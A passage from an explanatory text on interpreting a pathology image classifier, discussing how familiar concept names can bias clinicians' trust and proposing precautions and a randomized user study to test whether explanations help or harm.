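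None of the user studies above showed people the same result with and without a familiar name, so they do not measure how strong this effect is. One could measure it by showing the pathologist's colleagues the same example slides, with the name "fused glands" for half of them and a neutral label for the other half. If the vector mostly represents tint, the group with the neutral label should be more likely to notice that the slides are blue.

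The bias can also make people reject something true because it is unfamiliar. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), kidney specialists and obstetricians learned from a disagreement with the system only when its reasons seemed medically plausible. Otherwise, they dismissed new insights as artefacts of the algorithm. Clinicians might also dismiss the wavy tissue from the previous section, even if it turned out to be a real sign of cancer.

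### Making it easier to disagree

Some precautions can make it harder for the pathologist and her colleagues to accept a result just because it sounds right:

- **Test irrelevant concepts.** Kim and colleagues did this in their study of eye disease. The pathologist could test several, such as odd file numbers, and show her colleagues the results next to those for fused glands.
- **Record predictions first.** Just as the pathologist did before her tests, her colleagues should write down their own diagnosis and reasons before they see the classifier's.
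- **Hide the names at first.** Colleagues can describe what the top slides for a vector have in common before they learn what she calls it.
- **Show failures.** Examples should include slides that the classifier got wrong, with the same concept scores and explanations as the others. A user who sees only successes has no chance to learn when to overrule it.

She can then test whether her findings help by dividing her colleagues at random into three groups. The first group sees only the classifier's answers. The second is also told that the classifier uses fused glands, and the third is told this and about the classifier's two faults, which involve the stain and treatment. All three groups then look at new slides, including many that the classifier gets wrong. For each slide, they predict the classifier's answer, make their own diagnosis and rate how much they trust the classifier.

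For a treated patient with fused glands but no cancer, the classifier's typical score is 0.75. Colleagues who know about the fault can predict this score and overrule it. Colleagues who have heard only that the classifier uses fused glands have a reason to believe the score, because they can see the fused glands on the slide. If this second group accepts more wrong answers than colleagues who heard nothing, finding human knowledge in the classifier has made it less safe to use.
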